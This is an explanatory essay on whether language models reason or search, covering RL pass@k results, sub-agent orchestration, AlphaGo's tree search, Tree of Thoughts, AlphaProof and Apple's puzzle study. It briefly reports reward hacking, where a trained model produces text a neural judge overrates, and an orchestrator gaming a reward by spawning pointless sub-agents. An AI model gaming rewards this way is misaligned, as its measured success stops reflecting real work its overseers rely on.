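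*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) extended the comparison to 20 models trained from reasoning models and examined where their single-attempt gains came from. When the length limit was tight, most of the change came from whether the model finished within it. When the starting model had enough room, the gain came from more often solving problems that it could already solve sometimes. Problems that the trained model solved and the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the reverse cases, added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these apparent discoveries held up.

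*AuXSpec* (2026) describes an exception, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning, it outscored its starting model at every number of attempts up to 256. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and missed only one that the starting model did solve. It scored 88.2% with eight attempts, while the starting model scored 85.7% with 256. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so the starting model might have solved some of the 33 with thousands of attempts.

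Most of this evidence suggests that the training improves selection much more than it extends what a model can do. Better selection is still an important contribution. In an experiment described in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a base model wrote almost everything, and the trained model's choice replaced the base model's only where their most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model contributed better choices at a small number of points, and Newell and Simon thought intelligence lay in choosing well what to try next.

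Success at a large k is weak evidence that a base model can reason its way to an answer. A program that makes random moves in the 24 puzzle has a 90% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Pass@k also depends on an answer key to pick out the successes, which the trained model has partly learned to do for itself.

Yue's result is consistent with trained models reasoning. The base models' correct chains were often long and revisited earlier steps. If such a chain is reasoning when a trained model writes it, it is also reasoning in the rare cases when a base model writes it.

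### One long chain or many short ones

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can use it on one long chain or divide it among many short ones. For some problems, the short chains are nearly useless. In the five-cups example, a model that has to answer immediately after many shuffles may do no better than guessing, in which case a vote among 1,000 of its answers would do no better either.

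*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The model gets a list of links between numbered points and has to say which of two targets a starting point is connected to. It is connected to exactly one. A transformer can solve this with a single chain of thought whose length grows as a fixed power of the number of points. A majority vote over chains of fixed length is barely better than a coin toss on large graphs, even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the graph's size. Counting votes adds very little depth, so the chains and the count together can still do only what shallow circuits can compute, which is also the limit on a single forward pass. Like other results of this kind, the proof depends on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory.

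A simpler model shows why the problem is hard. Suppose the graph is two separate paths of 100 links each, and each step of a chain can look up the neighbours of one point. A chain can find out which target s leads to by following the path from s for 99 steps. With 49 steps or fewer, its chance of being right is exactly 50%, because it can't follow the path far enough to learn anything about the target. Having many such chains vote doesn't improve those odds.

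Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained small networks on graphs with a series of junctions, where a solver can go wrong at each one. A network trained to write only the shortest route could not tell which way to go. Its success rate matched that of a random walker, whose chance of finding the shortest route through d levels is

1 / (3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹).

For five levels, the chance of success is 1 in 768 per attempt. Even odds would take about 530 attempts, and each further level would multiply that number by four. A network trained on depth-first search traces that include the wrong turns solved the five-level graphs every time with a single long chain.

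They then took a network trained on direct paths, sampled its answers, and trained it further on the correct ones. This training, also a form of reinforcement learning, raised its rate of valid solutions on three-level graphs from 21% to 92% in four rounds. It also changed how the network solved the problem. The network's chains grew longer than any in the original training data, and it relied increasingly on backtracking, which those data did not contain.

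The researchers chose these graphs as an extreme case to show the difference, but three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern. They needed about 1,000 tokens on a graph problem before they beat guessing. Once the chains were long enough, adding more of them was a better use of computation. Qin's finding that backtracking helped more on sudoku than on Countdown, which takes far fewer steps, fits this pattern too.

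*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several attempts by the same model at the same question. On mathematics tests, choosing the shortest chain instead of a random one raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while choosing the longest lowered it. This is compatible with the advantage of long chains. A model needs enough room to do all the steps, but an attempt that runs much longer than the others has probably got into difficulty.

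### Dividing a task among sub-agents

The attempts described so far run independently of each other. Developers now also build systems in which one run of a model directs others. In 2025, Anthropic explained its Research feature with the example of finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's description at length.

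A lead run first plans its approach and saves the plan, so that it is not lost if the text grows too long for the model to read. It then splits the task and starts several sub-agents, typically three to five at once. Each gets an objective, a format for its results, advice on which tools and sources to use, and the limits of its part of the task. The sub-agents search the web separately, each with its own context, so none has to read what the others found. Each returns a condensed result, and the lead run merges these into an answer.

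In Anthropic's internal tests, a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 working alone. On the question about board members, the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. A language model judged these tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*.

A single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the multi-agent system used about 15 times as many as a chat. Some of the multi-agent system's advantage over a single agent may therefore come from using nearly four times as many tokens, not from how it divided the work. The system also needed careful instructions, because early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question.

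Anthropic steered its lead run mainly through written instructions. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot instead trained a model to direct sub-agents. Reinforcement learning changed only the lead run, which the company calls the orchestrator, while the sub-agents' parameters stayed fixed. Training both at once would have made it hard to tell which one had caused a wrong answer.

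The main reward was for completing the whole task. With that alone, the orchestrator tended to do everything itself, so Moonshot added a reward for starting sub-agents. That encouraged it to start many pointless ones, so Moonshot also rewarded sub-tasks that the sub-agents finished. Both extra rewards shrank to zero during training, which left the orchestrator to learn when dividing the work helped complete the task.

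Moonshot limited the orchestrator by what it calls critical steps. At each stage, these are the lead's own steps plus those of its slowest sub-agent:

critical steps = Σₜ (lead's steps + maxᵢ sub-agent i's steps).

Suppose the lead takes one step to start three sub-agents, which then take 10, 12 and 30 steps. That counts as 31 critical steps, although the system has done 53 steps of work. Adding a fourth sub-agent for a different task wouldn't lower the count, but splitting the 30-step job evenly between two sub-agents would lower it to 16. The measure rewards saving time but doesn't penalize extra computation.

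On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with sub-agents. But a single K2.5 that threw away old material when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement was possible without sub-agents. Sub-agents had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, which involves gathering many items of information, K2.5 with sub-agents reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent.

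Later versions run more sub-agents. Moonshot reports up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps for K2.6, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). More sub-agents don't guarantee better results, though. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

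Dividing a task is different from searching for a solution, even when the task is to search the web. To compile the list of board members, the system needs every part of it. If five sub-agents each have a 90% chance of getting their part right, the whole list is right only 59% of the time. Errors matter far less when five sub-agents each try the same problem and one success is enough. For the 24 puzzle, a lead run could give each sub-agent a different first step, read the results, and pick the one that reached 24. That would be a search even if no sub-agent tried more than one line of working.

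### The model or the whole system

If a program runs a model 100 times and a proof checker picks out the one valid proof, a search has taken place, but it isn't obvious what did the searching. No single run considered an alternative. The checker tested all 100 attempts but didn't generate any, and the program that connects the model to the checker may be only a few lines long.

In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati writes that nothing about how people train and use language models suggests that they can do principled reasoning. In his view, the models are useful for generating candidate solutions, and outside verifiers guarantee that an accepted answer is correct.

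He is right that the guarantee comes from the checker. If a random generator replaced the model, every proof that the checker accepted would still be valid. But the system would almost never find one, because nearly all random text is gibberish and the checker gives no information about where to look. The model is mostly responsible for finding the proof, just as a person who solves a 24 puzzle deserves the credit even if a pocket calculator checked the arithmetic.

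The opposing view is that a system can reason even if it needs an outside check. Mathematicians who run their proofs through a checker are still reasoning, as are engineers who test their designs and people who work with pencil and paper. Requiring soundness would also rule out most human reasoning.

It also matters how much of the system is the model. In simple repeated sampling, the attempts are compared entirely outside the model. In Anthropic's system, a run of the same kind of model splits up the task, reads the results and selects what to keep. The model makes these comparisons in text it writes, so it is artificial to say that the system searches but the model doesn't. Training can also enable the model to do some of a verifier's work itself. In Yang's comparison, models trained on a verifier's rewards were right more often on a single attempt without a verifier.

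The original argument is only about a model generating text, so its defender can accept that the larger system reasons. Accepting this weakens the defender's position only a little for repeated sampling with a proof checker, but more for a lead run and its sub-agents, because nearly all of that system is a model generating text.

The distinction matters in practice when there is no verifier. Nothing like a proof checker can verify a model's advice on a patient's treatment, so a system of many runs has to rely on the judgement of its models.

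## Tree search in AlphaGo and in language models

Repeated sampling evaluates only finished answers, so it uses as much computation on an attempt that went wrong in its first line as on one that succeeded. Tree search also evaluates unfinished answers, and uses each new result to choose which one to extend next. AlphaGo became stronger than any human player this way, and researchers have tried several times to add a similar search to language models.

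### How AlphaGo chooses a move

The simplest version of the program is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single neural network serves as both its policy and its value function. The value ranges from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The search builds a tree that starts from the current position. It grows in rounds, which Silver and colleagues call simulations, and each round has four stages:

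1. Select: starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising move at each point until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated.
2. Expand: it adds that position's possible moves to the tree.
3. Evaluate: it runs the network once on the new position, which gives a probability for each of those moves and a value for the position.
4. Back up: it returns along the path to the start, adds one to the visit count of every move on the way, and updates each move's average value with the new result. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the value changes sign at each turn.

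In the first stage, the most promising move is the move a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value of the positions explored through that move, or 0 if there are none yet. P(a) is the policy's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is large for moves the policy gives a high probability and shrinks as the search tries them.

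Suppose there are two moves, and c is 1. The policy gives A 90% and B 10%, but B is actually better: every position reached through A has a value of 0.1, and every position reached through B has a value of 0.6. (Real values would vary.) The first simulation tries A, the favourite. After that, the scores develop like this:

| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
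|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | A |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.46 | 0.20 | A |
| 10 | 9, 0 | 0.37 | 0.30 | A |
| 13 | 12, 0 | 0.340 | 0.346 | B |
| 14 | 12, 1 | 0.35 | 0.78 | B |
| 57 | 12, 44 | 0.618 | 0.617 | A |

At simulation 13, for example, A scores 0.1 + 0.9 × √12/13 and B scores 0 + 0.1 × √12/1. B's first result is so good that by the 25th simulation the search has tried B more often than A, and it chooses B every time up to the 56th. The search then tries A again because A's bonus has been growing slowly.

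When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, which might rest on one lucky evaluation. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. The name "Monte Carlo tree search" comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by playing random games from it to the end. The version that beat Lee Sedol still did some of this, but AlphaGo Zero evaluates positions with its network alone.

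The search depends heavily on the policy. With the same numbers, it would take about a million simulations before the search tried a move with a probability of one in 10,000, like Move 37. The search would try it sooner if c were larger, or if the moves with high probabilities had negative averages, because an untried move starts with an average of 0. In training games, AlphaGo Zero also mixes random noise into the probabilities for its next move, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the policy gives a low probability.

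### What the search adds

Silver and colleagues also entered the network in a tournament without its search, so it played whichever move it rated most probable. They used the Elo scale, on which a player who is 200 points ahead wins about 75% of games. The network alone was rated 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds per move, was rated 5,185. This difference implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though no rating scale is reliable over such a wide gap.

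The network was still a strong player. AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 with search. Even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network should therefore win more than a third of its games against that program. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), the first AlphaGo paper, reported that AlphaGo's networks alone played as well as the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

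AlphaGo Zero's network became this good by imitating its own search. Training moved its value towards the actual result of each game, and its policy towards the share of visits that the search had given each move. In the example, the policy started at 90% for A and 10% for B, and after 56 simulations the visits were 12 and 44, so training would move the policy towards 21% and 79%. The next search would start by favouring B and could look for a better move. After three days of this training, starting from random play, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

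This is called amortised search. Training stores the results of earlier searches in a network's weights, so the network can produce a good move without searching again. The word "amortised" comes from accounting, where a company spreads a large cost over many years.

### Grandmaster chess without a tree

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far amortised search can go. They took 10 million human chess games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each move, and the resulting 15 billion estimates would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To play, their program scores each legal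 move with the transformer and picks the one with the highest score.

The model reached a rating of 2,895, grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, solved using a search of 400 simulations. Memorisation can't explain this, because only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, and almost every new game soon reaches positions nobody has seen before.

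However, the transformer was weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. Its rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299, and in a tournament among programs, Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move was 412 points ahead of it. Search with 400 simulations also added 440 points to the better of Leela Chess Zero's two networks in that tournament, and 478 to the better of AlphaZero's.

The transformer also had trouble finishing games from winning positions. If several moves all looked certain to win, it might begin one winning plan and switch to another on the next move, since it had no record of which plan it had been following. Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the program's play included a little real search.

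Whether the rest counts as "no search" depends on the definition. The program compares the values the transformer gives to all the legal moves, usually about 30, which is greedy search one move deep. The researchers also trained a small network to predict Stockfish's move directly, without comparing moves. It solved 65.7% of puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that scored every move, but most of the gap was probably because it had far fewer training examples. The transformer may also look ahead internally, as Leela's network does.

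A trained network can sometimes judge a chess position better than a search can. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that correctly evaluates a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out forever, and finds the only move that draws. Looking ahead helps little with a fortress, because the position is much the same 20 moves later.

### Trading training for search

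If training can store the results of search, it should be possible to measure how much training replaces a given amount of search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards of up to 9 × 9, and varied the number of positions searched during play from 1 to 512.

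Ten times more computation in training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computation at play time. A program that searches 512 positions per move could therefore search about 34 after ten times the training, and do without a tree after about 200 times. The extra training is worthwhile if the program will play millions of games, but not if it will play only one. Jones had thought of computation at play time as much cheaper than computation in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

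Hex on a small board is an easy case, because a network can learn to play it almost perfectly in three hours on one graphics card. In chess, the networks trained by Ruoss and colleagues did not match Stockfish, and the researchers were unsure whether larger networks would.

A network like this relies on earlier reasoning, because Stockfish did much of the work of comparing alternatives before the game began. But it doesn't literally repeat the results, since most of its positions are new. This fits Newell and Simon's view that a solver who knows enough doesn't need to search. The lack of search becomes important when the network is wrong. AlphaGo Zero might discover its mistake if it searched for another minute, whereas the network alone will give the same answer no matter how much time it has.

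The same question arises for language models. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes training as improving a general policy stored in the weights, and search as improving the answer to one problem. Reinforcement learning connects the two. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 16 responses to a question and made the successful ones more probable, it was storing the results of a simple search in the weights. A reasoning model that answers correctly on its first attempt may be benefiting from thousands of failed attempts during training.

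### Tree of Thoughts

In 2023, Yao and colleagues put a language model inside a tree search. An ordinary program ran the search, and GPT-4 acted as both policy and value function. For the 24 puzzle, GPT-4 first suggested possible steps, such as 10 − 4 = 6. It then rated the chance of making 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", rating each position three times. The program kept the five most promising positions, prompted GPT-4 for next steps from each, and repeated the process until no steps were left.

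They tested this on 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9% |
| Best of 100 chains, chosen with an answer key | 49% |
| Tree, keeping one position at each step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping five positions at each step | 74% |

Greedy search, which kept only one position, produced more than half of the improvement. Comparing several steps before choosing one helped more than keeping a wide tree.

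The tree also used much more computation than a single chain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that it made about 280 calls to the model per puzzle, four for each of about 70 positions. The 100 chains are therefore a fairer comparison, and the tree still did better, even though the chains had the help of an answer key.

The benefit depended on the model and the task. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved only 19% of the puzzles with tree search. On the school word problems in GSM8K, GPT-4 already scored 86% with an ordinary chain of thought, and a simple version of tree search raised this to 90%.

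On small crosswords, a bad value function sometimes made the search reject a correct grid. The program abandoned a position if GPT-4 judged that one of the remaining clues was impossible to fill, but GPT-4 didn't recognise some rare words, such as "agend", an old form of "agendum". When the researchers switched this pruning off, the search found correct solutions to three puzzles it had not solved with pruning. Its results were still worse overall, because it spent so much time on hopeless positions.

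Reasoning models can now go back over their own steps in a single chain, so a puzzle of this kind no longer needs an outside program to run the search. But Tree of Thoughts showed that GPT-4 could suggest useful alternatives and judge them well enough to guide a search, although it did neither when it wrote out a single chain on its own.

### Why language is harder to search than Go

DeepSeek tried to go further and copy AlphaGo's whole method, including the training. The model would break its answers into parts, a tree search guided by a value model would find good answers, and both models would learn from them. *DeepSeek-R1* lists this among the company's unsuccessful attempts. Tree search could improve answers when guided by a pre-trained value model, but DeepSeek could not get the model to keep improving by learning from its own searches.

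One reason was the number of possible steps. A Go player has at most 362 options, counting a pass, and AlphaGo's policy covers all of them. A ten-token step has around 10⁵³ possible versions, so a search can consider only the few that the model generates. If the step it needs isn't among them, searching deeper from the others won't help.

Sharon also points out that asking a language model twice for steps from the same position gives different suggestions, and that asking for five different options often gives five versions of the same idea. DeepSeek limited how many steps the search could add at each position, to keep the tree manageable. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that this limit can leave the search stuck on a line of steps that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

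The value function was another problem. It has to score half-finished arguments, and an argument doesn't end with a definite winner to learn from, as a game of Go does. DeepSeek found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to judge whether a step was correct. If a neural network does the judging, the model being trained tends to produce text that the network scores too highly, which researchers call reward hacking. AlphaGo's training works because the search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. If the values are unreliable, the search may choose no better than the network, which then has nothing to learn from it.

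Language also has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine exactly what the board looks like after a move. Suppose a model writes "so n must be even". Whether this brings it closer to a solution depends on whether n really must be even, which the search cannot determine. It is also hard to tell when two lines of working are equivalent. Go boards can be compared directly, but two paragraphs can express the same idea in completely different words, so the search may explore it twice.

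Later work suggests that these problems can sometimes be overcome. *DeepSearch* (2025) used tree search while training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with known answers. After 50 additional training steps, the model averaged about 63% on six tests, at a stage when longer training without tree search was bringing only marginal gains. Because the model was small and final answers in mathematics are easy to check, this result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's experience with a far larger model and more general tasks.

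### AlphaProof and the proof checker

Tree search works much better if a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm to prove theorems in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A position in its search is a list of statements that still need a proof, and a move is a line of Lean code. Lean runs the line and either rejects it or returns the statements left to prove.

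For example, AlphaProof might have to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. It could split the problem into two cases, one where n is even and one where n is odd. It then has to prove both, so the split helps only if it can prove the harder case. The proof is complete and correct when no statements are left to prove.

Lean therefore provides an exact account of what each step does and a definite result at the end, both of which DeepSeek lacked. But a line of Lean can contain any mathematical expression, so the number of possible moves is still unlimited, and AlphaProof still has to learn which unfinished proofs are promising.

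At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it earned 28 of the 42 points, which is silver-medal standard. People had first translated the problems into Lean, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, while contestants have nine hours in total. On the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them while it looked for a proof, so it used both search and new learning to answer a single question.

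AlphaProof is a strong example of a language model taking part in a search, but it is not evidence about what a language model does when it writes an answer alone.

### Comparisons at equal computation

A tree search that uses 280 calls to a model ought to beat a single call, so a fair test compares it with other ways of using the same amount of computation. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) compared methods by the number of tokens they generated. It used Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and a value function trained for that model.

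One method was AlphaZero's search, with essentially the selection rule described above. Another, which they call ReSCALE, mainly changes how the search chooses among the first steps. It uses sequential halving, which works like a knockout competition. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, each candidate gets one simulation in the first round, and the worse half drops out. The remaining four get two each, and the last two get four each. The average accuracies were:

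| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero's rule | 56.0% | 56.7% | 53.6% |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1% | 57.9% | 58.4% |
| 24 puzzle, AlphaZero's rule | 74.4% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| 24 puzzle, ReSCALE | 71.6% | 83.4% | 85.3% |

With AlphaZero's rule, the largest search did worse than the medium one on both tasks. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that in the trees behind wrong answers, the search had kept returning to a few steps and neglected the rest. Since the program chooses the most visited step, an early mistake like this decides the answer, and a larger budget made the problem worse. Halving prevents this by guaranteeing every candidate a share of the simulations.

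The experiment also tested generating 32 complete answers and picking the one with the best value. This scored 53.4% on GSM8K with about 3,500 tokens, and 54.1% on the 24 puzzle with about 2,500. The small tree searches used fewer tokens and scored slightly higher on GSM8K and much higher on the 24 puzzle. One would expect a larger gain on the puzzle, because a bad first step ruins it and a tree search can drop that step early. However, the small-budget results on the puzzle varied widely with the settings, and Llama 2 is not a reasoning model. The experiment doesn't show whether tree search beats one long chain of reasoning that can backtrack, which is now the more important comparison.

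*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a search to small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the end of each paragraph of the chain of thought, the method compares possible openings for the next one, such as "Wait", "So" or "Then". It runs the model one token ahead for each option, scores the results for how promising they look and how much progress they make, and picks one at random, favouring high scores. Accuracy rose by 3.5 to 4 percentage points on average across four tests, and the chains became about 22% shorter.

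So a very shallow search can save computation overall. But part of the gain comes from a larger model's knowledge, because the method learned from that model which openings are promising. The researchers also cut chains off at 4,096 tokens, which favours any method that makes chains shorter. In a separate experiment, they used a larger model to choose only the first token of each step. Those tokens made up 2.9% of the text, but accuracy rose by 6.2 points on average without any search.

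### The dispute over o1 and o3

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users only a summary of its chain of thought. Outsiders had to guess how it worked, and many guessed that it ran a hidden tree search.

The guess seemed more plausible that December, when OpenAI announced results for its successor, o3, on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to be hard to solve from memory. An ordinary language model, GPT-4o, had scored about 5%. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 170 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that o3 appeared to search through possible chains of thought, perhaps similarly to AlphaZero's tree search, with another model presumably judging them. He said this was speculation.

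OpenAI described a simpler method for o1, in which reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively, including to notice mistakes and try a different approach. When o3 was announced, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from taking this training further.

The published figures fit that description. For 100 of the puzzles, o3 generated 33 million tokens at the cheaper setting, with 6 samples per puzzle, and 5.7 billion at the more expensive one, with 1,024 samples per puzzle. Both come to about 55,000 tokens per sample, a normal length for one long chain. Each sample could have been a small tree, but a single chain is enough to explain the figures.

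A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which outscored o1 on the 2024 AIME, 79.8% to 79.2%, by writing a single chain of thought. This showed that a model could match o1 without tree search, although it didn't show how o1 worked. R1 was weaker evidence about o3, since it scored only about 15% on ARC-AGI.

Chollet inferred how the system worked from how well it performed. A tree search would produce high scores on unfamiliar puzzles and need more computation to reach higher ones, but so would a long chain of thought that backtracks, or a vote among many chains. The number of tokens per sample was more informative than the score because it gives some evidence of how the system used its computation. Chollet was partly right, since generating 1,024 answers and choosing among them is a search, though over complete answers and outside the model.

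Critics can't conclude from a language model's mistakes alone that it isn't searching. AlphaZero's search rule scored lower on GSM8K with its largest budget than with its smallest, even though it was searching at both budgets.

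## Evidence from puzzles, planning tests and new mathematics

People arguing about whether language models reason mostly cite what the models can and can't do. Critics point to small puzzles that the leading models of early 2025 couldn't solve, and defenders point to famous mathematical problems that models solved in 2026. These results don't directly show how a model reached its answer, but some of the tests are much better evidence of this than others.

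### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known failures come from a study at Apple, published in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs from the first of three pegs to the last, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
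| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Turn two stacks of lettered blocks into one given stack, moving only top blocks | Grows roughly in line with n |

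"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked the moves one by one, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored close to zero, even when the ordinary models got extra attempts to match the reasoning models' computation. Claude's reasoning version was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, but the models' accuracy started to collapse at seven or eight.

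The models also wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains then began to get shorter, although most were far below the length limit. This shortening was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop a general ability to solve planning problems, and that there may be an inherent limit to how much extra thinking can help them.

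The study also contains some evidence that the models were searching. The researchers prompted each model to write out the full list of moves for every solution it considered, which let them extract the lists from Claude's chains and check them. On small puzzles, the correct list tended to come early, and Claude then wasted tokens on wrong ones. On medium puzzles, wrong lists came first and the correct one came later. On large puzzles, none of the lists were correct. Claude's behavior on the medium puzzles, trying several solutions and ending up with a correct one, looks very much like search, and these were the puzzles where the long chains helped.

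### Slips, limits and impossible crossings

The Tower of Hanoi can make a small weakness look like a collapse, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

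This model is equally accurate on each move with five discs or ten, so a steep fall in its score isn't evidence that it has reached the limit of its understanding.

A constant error rate per move only partly explains the failures, though. At a constant rate, a model that is nearly perfect over 31 moves should usually get well past move 50 in a larger puzzle. But with eight discs, the first mistake typically came at around move 40 or 50, and with twelve discs it sometimes came earlier than with ten. The models evidently became less accurate at each move as the puzzles grew, perhaps because they had more discs to track.

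Some critics blamed the errors on the randomness of sampling. Shojaee and colleagues ran R1 again with greedy decoding, and its accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes or earlier. At eight discs it solved none, compared with 18.2% under sampling. But reasoning models often get stuck in loops under greedy decoding, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. R1 solved almost none of the four-block problems this way, although it solved 44.1% of them with sampling.

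Another objection was that some answers were too long to fit within the token limit. A puzzle with 15 discs needs at least 32,767 moves. Even at five tokens per move, listing them would take about 164,000 tokens, more than twice the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs. They point out that the collapse began far below that size, where the full list fits easily and the first mistake comes early. They are right that the limit can't explain failures at eight discs.

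The most embarrassing objection was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot get across without breaking the rules, so failing to find a solution was not an error. The revised study keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It argues that its main finding survives because most of the models failed with only three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

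*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a rerun of two of the puzzles. Models still stumbled at around eight discs even when they could give their moves in stages, so the length of the answers does not fully explain the failures. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Large crossings of this type take many moves but are not very difficult, because a solver can find a pattern that works and repeat it.

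The shrinking chains are harder to interpret. A model might stop early because it has no other approaches to try, or because it has in effect given up on a list it is unlikely to get right. People also put less effort into a task they think is hopeless. The decline is a real weakness if the model could have solved the puzzle, but we can't tell from the length of a chain whether it could.

### Carrying out a procedure and finding one

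Much of the argument about Apple's study fails to distinguish finding a solution from carrying out a known procedure. The Tower of Hanoi tests almost nothing but the second ability. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disc to the next peg in a fixed rotation. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc. Anyone who knows this rule can solve a puzzle of any size without comparing alternatives.

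*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of this failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model without a long chain of thought, made 22 correct moves on a seven-disc puzzle. Move 23 should have moved the smallest disc, as every odd-numbered move does, but the model tried to put disc 5 on top of disc 3. It then made more illegal moves and ended at move 63 with the claim that all the discs had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. This is very poor bookkeeping, and a model that checked its own work should have caught it. But the failure has little to do with search, because the puzzle didn't require any.

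*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes preliminary tests of whether models have the procedure, separate from whether they can carry it out. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They were usually right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about understanding. They compare it to a student asking to use software in an exam on integration. The programs do show that the models could write out the method, so their failures at eight discs were failures to carry it out. But reproducing a textbook program from memory doesn't show that a model could have worked out the method itself.

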